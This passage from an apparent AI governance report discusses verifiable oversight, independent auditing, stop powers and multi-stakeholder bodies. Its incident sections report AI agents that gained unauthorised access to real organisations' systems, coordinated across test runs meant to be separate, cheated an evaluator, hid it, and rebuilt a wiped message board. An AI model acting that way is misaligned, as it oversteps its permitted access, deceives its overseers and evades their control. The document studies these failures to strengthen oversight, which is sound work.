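A company's answer counts only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a power to stop the company's work. Someone must have used that power or tested it in front of an independent observer, or the company must admit that neither has happened. "Our safety board reviews every release" includes none of these. A company would pass if it could say that Jane Smith has had the power to halt any release since 1 March, has reviewed 40 decisions and changed six after objections, and halted a training run in a supervised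 drill in June.

The number of stops is a poor measure of safety, because frequent stops may mean either a vigilant checker or careless work earlier. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, though a company could inflate that figure by recording trivial changes. They also want the company to record, before it acts, who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. A supervisor would read the full record and the public would get a summary. The objectors' names would stay confidential.

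If something went wrong later, a review would judge how the manager made the decision rather than how it turned out. Managers judged on outcomes might avoid difficult decisions to protect their records, as a surgeon can keep his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

The paper offers more argument than evidence. It lists fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervisors, but presents them as illustrations and does not claim they would work for AI. Three of its four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the answer. The four requirements are still useful to a regulator because a company cannot meet them with a general statement of good intentions.

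### How long warning signs can go unrecognised

The OpenAI incident of 2026 shows that access alone is not enough. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who cite a brief from a UN scientific panel, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Even employees looking at their own company's systems took about two months to get from the first sign to a proper assessment.

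It is less clear who was told. The paper does not name anyone who received the engineers' observations in May, which a decision record would show. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report that the company had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face. The newspaper had seen emails in which executives called for faster testing, and the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks. If that is right, some of the warnings reached people who could have acted on them but did not.

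Other companies may not know what is in their own records. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth. If each case appeared in a single transcript, about one transcript in 35,000 contained a case, and an inspector who read 1,000 at random would have had only a 3 per cent chance of finding one. Inspectors therefore need software that can search a company's complete logs, and the right to run it on them.

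The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, wants the law to require companies to report incidents. Its US policy director, Mackenzie Arnold, argued at an event described by LawAI (2026) that voluntary reports had proved insufficient and that someone should have the power to investigate serious cases. But a reporting deadline may not help if nobody has understood the warning. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, and a company could argue that it discovered nothing until its audit.

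One remedy is an earlier, internal deadline. The law could give staff three days to report any unexplained activity in a test to someone who can pause the test. This would produce false alarms, but a large developer could afford to investigate them. Examining 50 alarms a week, at two hours each, would take two or three extra engineers.

### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish two durations for each new model generation. The first, time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose scope it set in advance. The comparison matters because a company may start training the next model before anyone has finished examining the last one.

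In this invented example, a developer starts each generation of models as soon as the previous one is ready, and each takes a month less to build than the last. One team reviews the models one at a time and spends five months on each.

| Generation | Months to build | Ready in month | Review begins | Review ends | Months from ready to reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 5 |
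| 2 | 5 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 15 | 16 | 21 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 18 | 21 | 26 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 26 | 31 | 11 |

The reviewers work at the same speed throughout, but by the fifth generation their findings arrive 11 months after the model is ready. A second team would remove the queue and bring every wait back to five months. Even then, the developer would start training generation 5 in month 18, before anyone had finished reviewing generation 3 or 4. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such unfinished work "review debt".

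The developer could instead promise not to train a new generation until the review of the last one was complete. Generation 5 would then be ready in month 40 instead of month 20. No company is likely to accept that delay while its rivals carry on, so the paper proposes only that companies publish the two durations and their own rule for when the next step may begin. A binding rule would come later, once several companies had agreed to it.

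The two durations don't measure safety, since a review's length doesn't determine its quality. There is also no particular reason checking a model should take less time than building it. Companies could make their figures look better by starting to count building time late or by narrowing the review, so the paper proposes that an outside supervisor eventually measure both durations.

The only relevant measurement in the paper is the two-month delay at OpenAI. The authors accept that this one incident doesn't show the general ratio of building to checking. Nobody has yet shown how far checking lags behind building across the industry.

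### Who does the checking

An AI company could face checks from auditors it hires, government-approved private organisations, government evaluators working inside the company, or its own employees.

| | Who chooses them | Who pays them | What they can see | What they can do if the company ignores them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-hired auditor | The company | The company | Whatever the contract allows | Complain to the board or resign |
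| Independent verification organisation | Usually the company, from an approved list | Usually the company | Whatever the law or contract requires | Withhold approval or alert the regulator, if the law allows |
| Government evaluator inside the company | The government | Taxpayers or an industry levy | Potentially as much as an employee | Call on the regulator's powers |
| Whistleblower | Nobody | The company, as employer | Whatever the job involves | Go to a regulator or the press, at personal risk |

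Company-hired auditors are the quickest to arrange, but one who writes a harsh report may lose the client.

Verification organisations operate under a government licence, which officials can revoke. They may also compete to develop better tests, and they can pay higher salaries than a public agency. But they could instead compete by being lenient. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, developers would have been clients of the organisations that examined them.

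The draft SAFE AI Act would require government evaluators inside the company who don't depend on it for their pay. They are usually compared to bank supervisors, who can send a bank a letter, then a warning, then an order, and can finally withdraw its licence. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same commitment. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but object that the plan lacks the independent pay, escalating warnings and power to act that make bank supervision work.

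Supervisors can fail to act even when they are public employees. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Whistleblowers may know about things that no outsider thought to ask about. But a regulator can't rely on them as its main check, because it can't control when they will come forward or what they will know. They are most useful for catching a company that has misled its inspectors.

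### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

There is good experimental evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor, though the evidence comes from factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Under the usual system, each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its air and water pollution. The auditor sent the results to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

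The system had formal safeguards. The board had to recertify auditors every two years and could decertify any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. With fees that low, many auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

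In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the board on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around two cities. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system and randomly assigned each of these an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.

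Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. An auditor who invented readings on ten separate visits would have had about an 89 per cent chance of at least one being rechecked. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

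| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Rechecks that counted for the auditor | None | 20 per cent of readings |
| Extra pay for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29 per cent | About 6 per cent |

Under the usual system, auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors.

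About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution at plants in the new system had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) relative to the other plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues think this was because the board reserved its harshest penalties, which included cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit.

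The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the plants received all the changes together. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped. The researchers think the parts supported one another, because a flat fee without rechecks would leave room for bribes, and rechecks would do less if plants could still hire lenient auditors. The new system did not make plants more likely to submit an audit. In each year, between a quarter and just over a third of the plants in each group did not submit one.

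Gujarat's auditors cheated even though they could lose their government certificates for it. Licensing AI verification organisations may work no better unless someone repeats a sample of their audits and companies can no longer choose who audits them.

An AI regulator could copy some parts of this more easily than others. An auditor can easily repeat another's reading when both use the same equipment and the law sets a limit. Similarly, a second evaluator could rerun a fixed test of hacking ability on a saved copy of a model. But part of an AI audit is judging whether safeguards are good enough, and two honest experts may disagree. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore work better for test scores than for overall verdicts.

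### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page voluntary agreement on AI safety. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They made four commitments but at first set no deadlines. On 3 December they agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, replaced xAI on the list of companies.

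| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment, and prevent unintended hacking | Announce a timetable by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks that the controls work and problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
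| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and there are no penalties. Duball reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump was also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but he did not say who would sit on it.

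Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That normally means the company also pays the auditor, which is how Gujarat's audits worked before the experiment. The accord is weaker in one respect, because its auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, whereas Gujarat's had to report to a regulator that could close a plant.

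Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an auditor might assess controls it had helped design. The gap is real, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who can audit.

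The accord still has some value. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" that leaves questions open. Six competitors have accepted the same structure, and a board that receives a written warning will find it harder to claim ignorance later. A company could also make its audit commitment enforceable in California by writing it into its SB 53 safety framework.

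The six companies could adopt most of the Gujarat reforms without waiting for Congress. They could pay equal amounts into a fund run by an outside body, which would set the fees and choose each company's auditor at random from a list of qualified firms. A different firm would repeat a fifth of the tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar fund for their own proposed body, with no contributor supplying more than 20 per cent. Six equal shares of about 17 per cent would fall within that limit.

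Assigning auditors at random would be harder with six companies than with hundreds of factories. Few firms can test a frontier model, and several of them already work for the companies they would audit. A developer might also refuse to show its secrets to a firm that had just examined a rival. The fund could let each company reject one auditor for a stated reason, but unlimited rejections would in effect let companies choose their own auditors again.

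Even if audits under the accord were honest, companies would not face the threat that probably made Gujarat's plants clean up. If an auditor reports that a company's controls don't work, the company has to answer only to its own directors.

### Whether staff may talk to outside evaluators

Outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. A test report may be accurate and still leave out the experiment that worried the people who ran it. If every conversation has to go through a manager, evaluators will hear mostly what the company wants to share.

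On 9 October 2026, ten days after the accord, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said its investigation found that the three had broken policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

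The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates frontier models. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

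The public evidence does not show who is right. An employee can break a genuine rule while doing what he reasonably believes is his job. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what information the three shared, whether METR already had permission to receive it, and whether OpenAI had treated similar breaches the same way. A company has good reasons to protect unreleased models and customers' data, and it can't let each employee decide what to disclose.

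The dismissals may make other staff more cautious about talking to outside evaluators, even if OpenAI was right about its policy. Employees who don't know what they are allowed to share have good reason to say less, and the evaluator may never learn what it missed.

Existing law gives limited help. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. This protection does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

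A legislature could add approved evaluators to the list and require them to keep what they hear confidential. Companies could also agree in writing with each evaluator which subjects staff may discuss without asking permission. If a company wanted to dismiss someone over such a conversation, an outside reviewer could examine the case first. During the review, the company could suspend the employee's access but keep paying them in full. This would limit the damage if the employee had leaked secrets, without punishing someone who had raised an honest concern.

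### Who can order a stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues have not seen any frontier developer say who outside the company can stop any of its actions. They propose a contract that would give a supervisor the power to block a short list of actions: starting a training run above a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set level of ability, and letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. The supervisor would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The chief executive could not dismiss the supervisor.

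The consequences of a stop depend on what it interrupts. Delaying a training run leaves expensive chips idle, and blocking a release loses the company sales. Halting agents that customers already use could disrupt a hospital or a bank, so the developer would need an older model ready to take over. Some agents also act too quickly for a committee to intervene, so the stop has to be automatic, as when a stock exchange suspends trading at a preset limit, with a person deciding only whether to restart.

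A contract is weakest when stopping would be expensive. In the earlier example, releasing a model 30 days early was worth about $277 million, so the company would do better to leave the contract if leaving cost less than that. Insurers, cloud providers and large customers could make leaving more expensive by refusing to deal with unsupervised developers, but Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that only a law would bind unwilling developers. To avoid penalising the first company to sign, they propose that the stops take effect only once a set number of developers have joined.

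Supervisors will sometimes stop a safe model. The contract could limit the damage by keeping emergency stops short, letting only the independent body extend them, and giving the company a quick appeal. Supervisors should also have to record each time they considered a stop and decided against it, because the Swiss regulator failed by not acting.

Companies can test their shutdown procedures before they need them. An outside observer could order a pause in a low-stakes training run without warning and time how long the company takes to comply. If it takes six hours to find someone with the authority to carry out the order, a runaway agent would also keep running for those six hours.

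## Bringing companies, researchers and the public into the process

Before anyone can audit a frontier developer's controls, someone has to decide what good controls look like. Developers' employees know the most about this, but most of the people an accident would hurt work elsewhere or are members of the wider public. Governments set up multi-stakeholder bodies to include both groups and independent researchers in the discussion.

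Governments want legitimacy as well as knowledge, because people are more likely to accept a rule if someone who shares their interests helped to make it. Rival companies often need a neutral place to agree on a standard, so that their test results can be compared.

These bodies can advise, write rules, certify that companies follow them, or make decisions themselves. A panel of scientists that reports to the UN only advises. The Forest Stewardship Council runs a certification scheme for timber, and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, decides which new domain endings to allow. A certifier needs to be more independent than an adviser, because ministers can disregard poor advice, but shoppers who rely on a certificate usually can't check it.

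### What makes such a body worth having

Much depends on who picks the members, because companies that choose which critics to invite can choose the mild ones. Money matters almost as much, because reading long drafts and attending dozens of meetings might take one employee several months. A large company would hardly notice the cost, but a charity with three policy staff would lose a good part of its year's work.

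Voting rules can cancel out a fair division of seats. On a board with five members each from companies, civil society and universities, a simple majority of eight can adopt a stricter safety test without any company's vote, even if two of the other ten members object. A two-thirds rule requires ten votes, so a single academic who sides with the companies can block the test. If the board works by consensus, any one company can block it. But companies that keep losing votes may leave a voluntary body, and then its rules no longer bind them.

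Publication lets outsiders see who asked for what and whether anyone disagreed. The regulator should also have to respond. It need not follow an advisory body's recommendations, but a law could require it to answer each one in writing within, say, 60 days. Without that requirement, officials can hold a consultation and then do what they had already planned.

### How the EU wrote its code of practice

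The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most ambitious attempt so far to involve a mixed group in writing rules for frontier models. It spells out how to meet duties that the AI Act states only in general terms. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups on transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. The chairs wrote the text. Nearly 1,000 participants from industry, universities and civil society could comment on it but had no vote.

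Work on the code began in September 2024. The chairs published drafts on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March, and the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act. Participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft.

Developers had an additional way to give feedback. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists feedback from a survey, the working groups and separate "provider workshops" for companies that supply models. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process using interviews and lobbying papers. They concluded that technology companies had "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules, Euronews (2025) reported. Civil society groups often could do little more than react with emojis on an online platform, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence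 over EU AI Code*. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper, which the campaigners obtained, in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

The complaints continued until the end of the drafting. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access just as the chairs were finishing the code. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the two campaign groups took a separate complaint about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudswoman, saying the Commission had failed to respond to it.

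The Commission and the chairs describe a more open process. The European Commission says its AI Office made sure that all participants had access to information and could "contribute meaningfully". The chairs wrote that feedback had led to substantial changes, and they asked participants to keep commenting on every part of the text. The AI Act also provides a legal reason to treat developers differently. It lets the AI Office invite them to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society and others may "support the process". Developers also have to carry out the commitments, and a chair needs to know whether a proposed test is possible.

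That justifies holding the workshops, but it doesn't show that the chairs gave others' comments equal weight. To judge that, an outsider would need a list of each developer's requests alongside the changes the chairs then made.

Some changes did favour the industry. The third draft made it optional for developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, which all of them had previously been required to do. Lobbying may explain the change. Another possible reason is that the Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, while much weaker systems can also discriminate. Under the final text, developers must still consider risks to fundamental rights, and must usually have outside evaluators test their most advanced models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, said that members had secured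 important provisions on rights and copyright but that developers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

Under Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for regulatory capture, the critics have good evidence that access was unequal and some evidence that the code shifted in the industry's favor. They have not shown that the unequal access caused the shift, or that the code would otherwise have served the public better.

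*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer is on the list.

Companies had leverage because the code needed their signatures, and a strict code that nobody signed would have been an embarrassment. The Commission also had leverage, because the Act let it impose common rules if the code was late or inadequate. A company that refuses to sign is also still bound by the Act. These two features make the code much stronger than a purely voluntary one. The risk now is that companies regain influence over how officials interpret it. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office,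 to help apply the code consistently, and campaigners will need to see its papers to notice a gradual loosening.

### The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and non-profit groups and universities soon joined. The founders promised to divide its board seats equally between corporate and non-corporate members. The partnership has since published guidance on synthetic media and on releasing large models safely, and it helped launch the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that went wrong.

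The digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI in October 2020, after about a year. In its resignation letter, it said that it had learned from its peers but had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted to ban facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and saw no prospect that the Partnership would agree. In *Partnership on AI 2020 Annual Report*, Finlay, then the Partnership's acting executive director, instead stressed the need for community in the field.

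Both accounts may be fair. A group that includes companies selling a product will rarely call for a ban on it, so campaigners who want a ban are better off working elsewhere. But Access Now's complaint about member companies' behaviour is more damaging, because it had joined to change that behaviour. Equal seats on the board gave it no way to make a company do anything.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum doesn't try to represent the public. It has published technical reports on testing and safeguards, and helped create a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats, and worrying new abilities.

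This kind of sharing is useful because the group is small and its members have similar problems. An engineer who discovers a way around one model's safeguards can warn a rival with a similar model. Companies are less likely to be frank about such things in front of campaigners or customers. But the public has no seat in the Forum and no right to see what its members share, and the Forum can't discipline the companies that pay for it. A regulator could let the exchange stay confidential, to keep its benefits, but require members to send the regulator every warning they send one another.

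### The AI summits

Since 2023 governments have also met companies and researchers at a series of international AI summits.

| Summit | What participants agreed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, UK, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | A scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with new editions in 2025 and 2026 |
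| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20, promised to publish safety frameworks | 12 had done so by the end of 2025, by the evaluator METR's count |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries backed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | The US and UK declined to sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration on sharing AI's benefits | Companies promised data on how people use AI, and tests in more languages |

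The Seoul pledge has probably had the most effect on what developers do. It asked each company to publish a framework setting out what level of risk it would find intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Eight of the 20 signatories had not published one almost a year after their deadline, and nobody could penalise them. But the pledge gave legislators wording to work from, and California's SB 53 has since made similar frameworks compulsory for large developers.

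The later summits paid less attention to catastrophic risk and more to investment and access. Company leaders have also taken a more central role. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how France, which hosted the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026, invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others to a working lunch with heads of government. A new AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include presidents and the heads of large technology companies, met in Geneva the next month. Such meetings can quickly produce promises from people with the authority to keep them. But the host decides whom to invite, and a different host can change the subject the following year.

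### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two linked bodies that were meant to last. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI brings together 40 experts from all regions to assess the evidence. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments discuss it with companies, researchers and campaigners. The panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*.

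The founders of the UN's AI panel wanted it to work faster than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports take six or seven years. The AI panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, in which it warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. A full report is due in 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) explains that the panel can also issue short briefs between reports, with less review.

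The first brief, in September, was about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. As Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise it, the agents had communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. After OpenAI wiped the message board they were using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee control over more capable systems. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

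Governments thus had an assessment that neither company had written, about two months after OpenAI's audit. That is quick for an international body, and it is the clearest example so far of the panel doing something a summit could not, although OpenAI had no duty to act on the assessment.

The panel's independence is less certain. The Secretary-General draws up a shortlist and the General Assembly appoints the members. The Council on Foreign Relations counts four of the 40 members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but doesn't say how much each gave or on what conditions. The panel also had not published its members' financial interests. They stress that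 this is not evidence of capture.

Tucker and colleagues also object to how the report handles disagreement. It presents a broad consensus and adds only that "no member endorses every point", so a minister can't tell which findings the experts disputed. The report also warns that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves, yet it relies heavily on developers' evidence for its own claims about what AI can do. The critics' proposals include published dissents, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pooled funding that no single donor can tie to a particular report. They are not hostile to the idea of such a panel, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating one.

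Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes it harder for them to reject the findings later but also lets them soften the wording. The AI panel's greater distance from governments helps it to be quick and blunt, but may also make its reports easier to ignore.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). Before it opened, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put national capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. That difference might not have emerged at a meeting of governments alone.

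The first Dialogue's main product was a summary by its two co-chairs. The new co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, have a harder task because they must also get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The General Assembly has not yet authorised any Dialogue after that.

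Agreement looks difficult. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the EU objected, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its concerns were mainly procedural. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. Governments that can't afford to send someone who understands AI to New York would benefit little from an invitation.

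### What forty older initiatives achieved

Other industries have had mixed bodies of this kind since the 1990s. MSI Integrity, a human rights organisation that began as a project at Harvard Law School, spent ten years studying them. Its report *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covers 40 international initiatives that set standards in areas such as palm oil, fishing and private security. More than 10,000 companies took part in them.

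To qualify, an initiative had to include more than one type of stakeholder in its main decision-making body, set standards for its members in more than one country, and affect human rights. MSI Integrity had developed criteria in seven areas, including monitoring, complaint handling, and transparency. It used them to look for patterns across the initiatives instead of scoring all 40 on every point.

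| What MSI Integrity looked for | What it found |
|---|---|
| Affected people on the governing body | 13 per cent of initiatives, and a majority on none |
| Unannounced inspections | Most did not require any |
| Published monitoring reports | Half of the initiatives it reviewed that monitored members |
| Names of suspended or expelled members | 11 of the 18 with power to discipline |
| A way for victims to complain | Missing in almost a third |
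| Recent direct study of the effect on people's rights | 5 of the 20 oldest |

MSI Integrity concluded that multi-stakeholder initiatives had failed as a way to hold companies to account. Campaigners usually needed company votes to pass a major reform, and companies could wear them down by delaying. If a company disputed a finding against it, the case could drag on, and in the worst cases the company left the initiative. Auditors had approved factories that later collapsed or caught fire. Governments and shoppers took membership as a sign of good conduct, so a weak initiative could reduce the pressure for a law.

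Participants were more positive about other kinds of work. They reported that the initiatives were good places to learn, experiment and build trust, and sometimes helped to spread better norms.

There are reasons not to apply these findings directly to AI. The study relied heavily on published rules and documents, so it may have missed improvements that weren't made public. It can't show how workers would have fared without the initiatives, and only one of the 40, the Global Network Initiative, dealt specifically with technology. *Rethinking MSIs*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, includes a reply that distinguishes initiatives that police suppliers from ones such as Fairtrade, which help small farmers reach a market. Still, companies quitting when findings go against them would be at least as serious a problem in AI, where losing two or three members could leave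 a body with little to oversee.

MSI Integrity found more promise in schemes that workers design and can enforce through contracts. A rough equivalent in AI would be a contract that lets a company such as Hugging Face sue a developer for breaking its published testing rules.

### ICANN and the limits of a success

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is the usual example of a body that works with companies, engineers, ordinary users and governments all taking part. Founded in 1998, this Californian non-profit coordinates the system that translates names, such as website addresses, into the numbers that identify computers. The US government gave up its special oversight role in 2016 without disrupting the internet.

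A council of companies and non-commercial users develops policy for generic domain endings, such as .com and .shop, and sends it to ICANN's board. If the council backs a policy by a large enough majority, the board can reject it only by a vote of more than two-thirds. Governments advise the board through their own committee, and the board needs 60 per cent of its votes to reject advice they all agree on. Groups of participants can act together to remove directors or reject a budget.

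ICANN also has power over the industry. A company that wants to run a generic domain ending, or sell names directly under one, needs a contract with ICANN, which can cancel it if the company breaks its terms. Companies have little reason to leave ICANN's system, because a domain ending that most of the world's computers don't recognise is almost worthless.

Even so, public participation has not always had much influence. In 2019 ICANN removed the limits on prices for .org names, which many charities use, although the great majority of more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change. A private equity firm then offered over $1 billion for the organisation that runs .org. ICANN's board refused consent in April 2020, two weeks after California's attorney general urged it to. Campaigners had fought the sale for months, but the involvement of a public official with legal power over ICANN probably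 mattered a good deal. ICANN can also be slow. It took applications for new domain endings in 2012 and did not open another general round until 2026.

ICANN's work differs from AI regulation mainly in the incentives to comply. Everyone online gains when a domain name leads to the same place for every user, so hardly anyone wants to break a rule that ensures this. But a developer racing to build frontier models may gain by breaking a safety rule. ICANN's experience is therefore a better guide to setting common formats for incident reports or test results than to deciding whether a dangerous model should be released.

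### Which jobs to give them

Mixed bodies are best at advising. They bring together facts that no single participant has, and their mistakes do limited damage as long as they publish dissents and someone else makes the decision. The panel's brief on Hugging Face and the scientific reports that began at Bletchley are both worth their modest cost. An advisory body for a national regulator should have some members whom neither companies nor ministers chose, and a budget to pay people who could not otherwise attend.

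Companies can write good technical rules if a public authority has the power to write its own when they fail, and to enforce the result. The EU code had both of these safeguards, while the Seoul pledge had neither until legislators supplied one of them. Independent chairs are better than a vote among the interested parties because they leave no company with a veto.

A mixed body of companies, researchers and members of the public is poorly suited to certification, because the companies it would inspect help to run it and can withdraw. The Gujarat experiment showed how much auditors' honesty can depend on who hires and pays them. A mixed body could help to design the tests, but a regulator should choose the inspectors and decide the penalties.

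Deciding by consensus works when everyone needs the same answer and participants would lose a lot by leaving. Neither condition holds when the decision is whether to halt a model's release. The developer wants a different answer from the people at risk, and a body that needs the developer's consent may still be looking for a compromise when the model goes on sale. An official with legal authority should make the decision, but outsiders should be able to give evidence beforehand and challenge the decision afterwards.

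## Agreeing and verifying limits between countries

An official with the power to halt a model's release can use it only in their own country. A halt will not protect anyone for long if the developer trains the model elsewhere or a foreign rival releases one just as dangerous. Governments can try to solve this problem by agreeing on common limits, but each then needs a way to check that the others are complying.

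### Why national rules leak

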